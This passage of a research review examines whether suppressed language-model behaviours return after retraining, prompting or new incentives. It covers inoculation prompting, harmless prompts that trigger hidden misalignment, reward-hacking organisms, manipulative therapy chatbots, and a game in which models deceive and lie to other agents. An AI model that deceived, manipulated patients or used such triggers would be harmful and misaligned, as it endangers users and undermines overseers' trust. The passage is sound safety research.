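Unrelated training often seems to undo suppression, but some of the behaviour's return may have nothing to do with the suppression. Suppose a model follows misleading hints 40% of the time, suppression cuts this to 10%, and later training raises it to 20%, reversing a third of the improvement. But if the same later training would have raised the original model from 40% to 50%, that training may simply make any model more suggestible.

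In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used four methods to train two small chat models to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". They then fine-tuned the resulting models for 125 steps on harmless instructions. The models followed hints more often afterwards, but so did the original models after the same fine-tuning.

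On Gemma-2-2B, between 19% and 45% of the improvement disappeared, depending on the method. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the original model's increase, the remaining relapse was not distinguishable from zero for any method. On Llama-3.1-8B, one method still lost 16% of its improvement after the same correction. That loss appeared in every run, but its margin of error included zero. The margins of error were wide throughout, so a moderate relapse is possible.

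The trained models still contained the mechanism behind the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues took a few components known to carry a hint's influence to the answer and reset them to the state they would have had without the hint. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the trained models' remaining errors, while resetting randomly chosen components corrected at most 12%. Jain and colleagues would predict that the mechanism survives, but here it did not produce a clear relapse beyond the general drift. Finding that a penalized chatbot still has the mechanism for manipulation would therefore not prove that harmless retraining will bring the manipulation back.

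Further training can weaken good behaviour in much the same way. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, took versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to behave less selfishly in test scenarios, and trained them further on the original model's answers to general questions. At the worst point, one version had lost 88% of its improvement. A version that had first been trained on documents about the desired principles lost at most 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. The further training improved the models' scientific reasoning, so a developer who tracked only ability scores would not have noticed the loss.

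In that experiment the models drifted back towards the original Qwen3-32B. The results of benign training in He and colleagues' study are consistent with the same drift. The narrow organism's exploit rate rose after supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, but only to 11–12%, well below the original model's 26.1% and the cheating version's 70.3%. Misalignment in the broad organism did not return. In the version suppressed with supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 3.62% to 0.88%, below the original model's rate. He and colleagues do not propose this explanation, and testing it would require giving the original model the same benign training, which they did not do.

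If harmless retraining mostly pulls a model back to its starting point, the danger depends on how the model behaved there. Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never manipulated therapy patients before Williams and colleagues trained it. A chatbot based on such a model might lose some of the effect of a penalty for manipulation and still rarely manipulate anyone. This reasoning does not apply to retraining that rewards manipulation, even if the developer intended only to reward longer conversations.

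### Never learning the material

The strongest evidence for lasting removal comes from models that never acquired the capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text on a hazardous area of biology. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter deleted all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.

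The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topic and did no worse on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on text about the topic for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards of that kind typically failed within a few hundred steps. The contrast supports the relearning test, because a model takes far longer to learn something than to resume showing something it had only stopped showing.

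But the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or together, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. An attacker with more data might also eventually succeed, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion they trained the models on.

A developer would struggle to do the same for manipulation. A list of suspicious terms is a workable first step for technical biology, which has its own vocabulary, but manipulation uses ordinary words. People flatter, shame and mislead one another in novels, advertisements, court records and family messages, so a filter that caught most manipulation would remove much of the text from which a model learns about people. It would also remove warnings that describe manipulative tactics to help people resist them.

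Even a perfect filter on the training data might not prevent manipulation. Someone who has never read a particular laboratory method is unlikely to reinvent it, but a model that understands loneliness and trust could probably work out how to exploit them. Removing that understanding would make a therapy chatbot useless. Leaving exploitable users out of the simulated conversations is much easier, but it prevents only the skill that training with them would add.

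### From exam questions to manipulation

These studies suppressed reasoning, coding, factual knowledge, susceptibility to hints and a general tendency to give bad advice, but none measured manipulation skill. How far their results apply to a penalized chatbot depends largely on where the chatbot's manipulation skill came from.

If the chatbot could already manipulate people before it was trained with exploitable patients, the skill is like the reasoning in Sheikh's experiment, which also predated the later training. A small amount of retraining would probably bring it out, unless the penalty damaged the skill more than the accidental suppression damaged the reasoning. But a copy never trained with exploitable patients would have the same skill, so the relearning test would show little or no difference in how much retraining the two need.

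Whether further training would bring back skill that exposure added is harder to predict. The narrow organism learned to cheat in a short stage of training and then learned not to, as the chatbot would with a late penalty. But cheating from a hint needs no skill that could be kept or lost, so this result doesn't show whether manipulation skill would survive. Manipulating someone over a long conversation takes a sequence of choices, and the model might lose part of that sequence and keep the rest. Nobody has tested how many examples it would take to restore the lost part.

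The type of retraining also matters. Gupta and colleagues, He and colleagues, and de la Fuente and Conmy all retrained their suppressed models on written examples. A company that wants longer conversations would more likely use reinforcement learning, which can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes. If a penalty has made manipulation very rare, the model may find another way to keep patients talking before it tries manipulation again. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered hidden skills with reinforcement learning, but they first trained the models on weak demonstrations so that the models would attempt the task.

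Whether the developer publishes the weights may matter more than any of this. If it keeps them private, it controls all later training and can test for manipulation after each round. Once it publishes them, anyone willing to collect manipulative conversations can train the model on them, and the suppression has to withstand that training. PEARL withstood 18,000 examples of insecure code, but 2,000 examples of cheating brought back a substantial amount of the narrower fault.

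## Whether prompts and changed incentives bring it back

Most people who might want the therapy chatbot to manipulate somebody cannot retrain it. A company that builds an app on it can write its instructions, while a patient can only type messages. A latent skill is useful to them only if prompts alone can bring it out. Instructions clearly affect a model's propensity to manipulate, since Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues over three times as often when told to as when it only had a hidden goal. It is less clear whether a model that learned a skill under one instruction, or while behaving in one way, can still use it when the instruction or behavior changes.

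### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting is a training method that depends on whether prompts can bring a trained trait back. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for an unwanted trait, then drops the instruction before release. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English without the instruction, though often still in capitals.

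Their explanation is that training changes a model most when the examples surprise it. Suppose the model only has to choose between Spanish and English, and picks Spanish with probability p = σ(θ), where σ is the usual S-shaped curve. A Spanish example then pushes θ upwards by an amount proportional to:

∂ log p / ∂θ = 1 − p

If p is 1% without the instruction, the push is 0.99, but if the instruction raises p to 95%, the push is only 0.05. Since the instruction already makes the model likely to use Spanish, training should do little to change how it responds when nobody asks for Spanish.

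The method also works on more dangerous traits, such as the broad misbehaviour that training on insecure code can cause. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of such code. When prompted without that sentence, the trained model very rarely gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, though it still wrote insecure code. The same sentence worked for examples of cheating on tasks, and even of odd taste in art and music.

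A developer could try this with exploitable patients by telling the chatbot to manipulate them throughout training and then dropping the instruction. Unlike an early penalty, this would give the chatbot plenty of practice at manipulation. Tan and colleagues studied only supervised training, but *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the method cut misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90% in large-scale reinforcement learning. The paper also warns that in reinforcement learning the instruction can lead the model to try more of the unwanted strategies.

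Inoculation did not remove the trait. Tan and colleagues found it relatively easy to get harmful answers from the inoculated models with prompts such as "You are evil". The harmless prompt "You write secure code" also produced some harmful answers. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to show the trait only when something in the prompt triggers it.

### Harmless prompts as triggers

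A model that gives harmful answers after reading "You are evil" may only be obeying the prompt. Harmful answers to harmless prompts are therefore better evidence that training left the model with a harmful tendency. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious-assistant instruction. Prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" drew harmful answers from these copies, but not from the original model or from copies trained on secure code.

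Even an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger. In another experiment, the training data included 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the training data. Inoculating with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this rate to near zero in most runs. Putting the instruction back raised it to nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in some models. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

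Dubiński and colleagues also tested remedies closer to ordinary safety training. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When prompted to put its answers in a code template, it gave harmful ones 22.3% of the time. Similarly, Williams and colleagues' safety data made their policies behave better on standard tests but not with gullible patients.

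Much less harmful behaviour remained when training on harmless chat followed the insecure code. After 10,000 harmless examples, the model gave harmful answers only 0.41% of the time when prompted with the code template, though that was still about ten times the rate without the template. The risk in any one conversation is small, but a chatbot that talks to millions of people could still do a lot of harm. A late penalty also trains good behaviour after bad, so this result is fairly encouraging about penalties, at least for the propensity to misbehave.

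In reinforcement learning, unlike in most of these experiments, the policy learns from its own replies. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered harmful answers to other questions. The exact training instruction still did so 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for a copy trained on another model's wrong answers. Not every model they tried improved, so a policy trained on its own conversations may still have triggers.

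### Predicting which prompts work

If harmless prompts can revive a suppressed behaviour, developers need a way to predict which ones will. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a predictor in the model's hidden states. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance, with the malicious-assistant instruction in every example. They then tested 18 prompts, ranging from "You give bad advice" to "Be practical and decisive".

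For each prompt t, they recorded the model's internal state h just before it began to answer a question q. They compared this state with μ, the average state in the inoculated training examples:

a(t) = average over q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so a high a(t) means the prompt puts the model in nearly the state it was in during training. For comparison, Kwon and colleagues used a separate program to score how close each prompt was in meaning to the training instruction.

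The smaller model gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. The table shows how well each measure predicted the strength of a prompt's effect, where 1 means a perfect ranking of the prompts. The rows on capitals come from a second experiment, in which the suppressed trait was writing in capital letters.

| Suppressed trait | Model | Similarity of internal state | Similarity of the prompt's text |
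|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A prompt's text was a particularly poor guide to whether it would bring out capitals. "Do not write in uppercase" is about the same subject as the training instruction but asks for the opposite. A prompt to speak like a town crier might well bring out capitals, even though it never mentions them.

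Kwon and colleagues point out that these are correlations. They did not push the model's internal state towards the training state and check whether the behaviour returned, so the similarity may only accompany the real cause. Some of the prompts also asked outright for bad advice, which might move the internal state and produce harmful answers even in a model with no suppressed trait. The study covers two behaviours in one family of small models.

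If the finding holds more widely, instructing a penalized chatbot to "be manipulative" may not be enough to test it. Prompts that recreate the training conversations, with a lonely patient and notes on his character, might work better. These experiments show how a propensity returns, but harmful answers and capital letters take no skill to produce, so the results don't show how well the model would perform a difficult task once the propensity was back.

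### Skills that were new to the model

Riché and colleagues tried inoculation prompting on a skill the model did not have. They trained it to answer in French written in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word. The model could not use the cipher on request, so no instruction could make the examples less surprising. The model learned the cipher despite the inoculation prompt, and used it even when that prompt was absent. The skill was weak, since the French was still poor after 50,000 examples.

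If the therapy chatbot could already manipulate people when told to, the result suggests that an inoculation prompt might keep it from doing so unprompted, but the skill would have predated the training. A new skill might escape the inoculation and be available under ordinary instructions. Not every new skill may spread so freely, though. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) notes that a fixed instruction in training can make both wanted and unwanted traits depend on features of the prompt.

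As an alternative, Riché and colleagues put the unwanted trait in a removable set of extra weights, which they call an inoculation adapter. They train the adapter to show the trait, attach it while the model learns its main task, and discard it before release. The basic version largely prevented the model from learning the cipher, and in three other tests they found no new triggers. An automated search also found no triggers that the original model lacked. But the basic version tended to weaken the wanted trait as well, and nobody has tried the method on manipulation.

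A more direct test of whether skill depends on behaviour comes from an exploratory experiment with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The model learned two tasks at once, each in its own style. For instance, it might answer one kind of question in bold type and the other in plain text. The test then asked for each task in the other style. The performance gap measures how much ability the switch costs, and in its simplest form is:

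G = 1 − (accuracy in the other style / accuracy in the trained style)

A model that solves 60% of problems in the trained style and 30% in the other has a gap of 0.5. The gap is 0 if the skill transfers completely and 1 if it does not transfer at all.

The model had little or no prior ability on the tasks. In the lookup task, it had to find two numbers in a table, subtract one from the other and look up the result in a second table, though its instructions never mentioned the subtraction. Another task was to answer questions about events of 2024, about half of them too recent for its original training. The hardest task was solving chess puzzles.

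| Change of style | Lookup and recent events | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Bold or plain type | Almost complete transfer | Substantial gap |
| Hesitant or confident tone | Almost complete transfer | Substantial gap |
| With or without written reasoning | A growing gap on recent events | Almost no usable results |

A model that learned to reach an answer in steps may need those steps, which would explain the gap for written reasoning. The chess result is more surprising, because bold type has nothing to do with chess. Late in training, the model even got worse at chess in the other style. Skill and style may become more closely tied on harder tasks, but the chess answers were also longer, which could have contributed to the gap.

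The model often stopped following the instruction to switch styles, and this happened sooner with chess. The experiment counted results only while the model followed the instruction at least half the time. At that limit, half the answers in a plain-text test could still be in bold. If switching reduced the model's accuracy by 40% but answers in the old style were as good as before, the measured gap would be only 0.2. Some of the apparent transfer on easy tasks may therefore not be real, particularly for bold and plain type, where compliance fell most.

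All of this was supervised training, whereas a chatbot would learn manipulation from simulated patients' ratings. Bold type is also a far smaller change than going from caring for a patient to exploiting him. If a harmless difference in style can keep a model from using some of its chess ability, a difference in purpose might keep it from using more of its social skill. But caring and exploiting require many of the same skills, such as recognizing loneliness, and training on many kinds of conversation might teach those skills more flexibly.

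Flattering a patient who already wants a drink is probably closer to the lookup task, because it takes one or two steps and a model can do it in almost any style. Winning over a wary patient across 30 messages may be more like chess, because each message limits the next and the model has to adapt to the replies. If so, a prompt could bring back almost all of the model's crude manipulation but only some of its skilful manipulation.

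### Changed incentives

A model can manipulate without being asked to if the situation rewards it. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) measured how incentives affect deception in a game for four AI agents. The agents can enter any of four rooms, three with food and one called the death room. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two who share score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent who enters the death room loses a point. One agent secretly learns which room is the death room, and all four then have 35 seconds to talk before voting for a room.

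The informed agent can win without deceiving anyone, by warning the others and still agreeing with them on a food room for itself. Without any instruction to deceive, it did so in 73% of games overall, with rates ranging from 6% to 100% across eight leading models. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include staying silent while another agent heads for the death room.

They then made one of two changes to the game:

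- **Known informant.** All the agents learned that one of them knew which room was deadly, but not who.
- **Higher stakes.** The informed agent learned that the death room was permanently fatal.

The known informant greatly reduced deception in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol went from deceiving in 90% of its games to none, and Claude Opus 5 from 100% to 18%. Raising the stakes substantially reduced deception only in Claude Opus 5, which still deceived in 76% of its games. Casey and colleagues suspect that the known informant worked because the other agents pressed for the information, which made it harder to stay silent even though the points were the same.

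However, games classed as misleading, in which the informed agent made a false statement about a room or its own knowledge, rose from 1 to 42 out of 392. The agent denied knowing which room was deadly in nearly all of these games, and Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of the 42. A chatbot that usually deceives by omission might similarly start to lie when a suspicious patient questions it.

The models themselves stayed the same, so the drop from 90% to zero was a change in propensity and does not measure skill.

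The outcomes of the game do not measure skill either. In 88% of the original games with an honest informed agent, at least one uninformed agent entered the death room, because the uninformed agents often doubted its warnings. A count of victims would therefore make honest agents look skilled at deception. To measure skill, researchers would have to instruct every model to lure a given agent into the death room and compare the results with those of models instructed to warn that agent.

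Casey and colleagues also found that deception stayed suppressed when a model had an incentive to deceive. An open model, Qwen3.6-27B, deceived in 86% of its games before any treatment and in 6% after a form of honesty training. The training situations were quite different from the game, so the effect carried over to a new setting where deceiving could still pay. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty while it played brought the rate to zero. These results count against the claim that a new incentive will readily revive suppressed behaviour. But each version played only 49 games, and nobody told the honest versions to deceive.

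The game is also an imperfect guide to how a therapy chatbot would behave. Agents in the game are told to maximize their scores, and the informed agent's knowledge is treated as secret, so a model may regard deception as within the rules. When a company rewards its chatbot for longer conversations, the conflict with the patient's interests is less obvious, and the chatbot would have to discover on its own that making a patient dependent prolongs conversations.

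### What a prompt could call up

A simple instruction can bring back some skills. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at knowing when not to give advice during emotional support, scoring 2.44 points lower on a ten-point scale. Instructing GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its score by 3.46 points, which put it above GPT-4.1's usual level. Huang and colleagues conclude that the ability had been suppressed, not lost. However, language models did the scoring, and holding back advice is fairly easy for a model once it is told to.

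Together with the lookup task, this suggests that a model can use the skill at will when the manipulation is simple. The trigger experiments suggest a tendency tied to the training conditions, since the behaviour returned most strongly when something recreated them. Only the chess puzzles suggest that skill itself can be tied to those conditions, and they are weak evidence. A jailbreak can make a model more willing to misbehave, but it would not by itself give the model a skill it lacked.

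The timing of a penalty would probably affect which kind of skill the chatbot has. If the penalty starts late, the chatbot first practises by manipulating simulated users, and a prompt that recreated those conversations could restore the behaviour along with whatever skill survived. If the penalty starts early, most of the chatbot's practice comes from honest conversation, and an instruction to manipulate would require it to use that practice for the opposite purpose. If manipulation is like chess, some of the skill would not transfer, which is another reason to start the penalty early.

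A developer could test for hidden skill by telling the penalized chatbot, and a copy never trained with exploitable patients, to manipulate simulated patients. Each would get the order as a plain instruction and again in a prompt that also imitates the training conversations. Suppose the copy succeeded with 30% of patients under both prompts, while the penalized chatbot succeeded with 30% under the plain instruction and 45% under the imitation. The penalized chatbot would then have extra skill, but only in conditions like those of its training. If it reached 45% under both, anyone able to write its instructions could use that skill.
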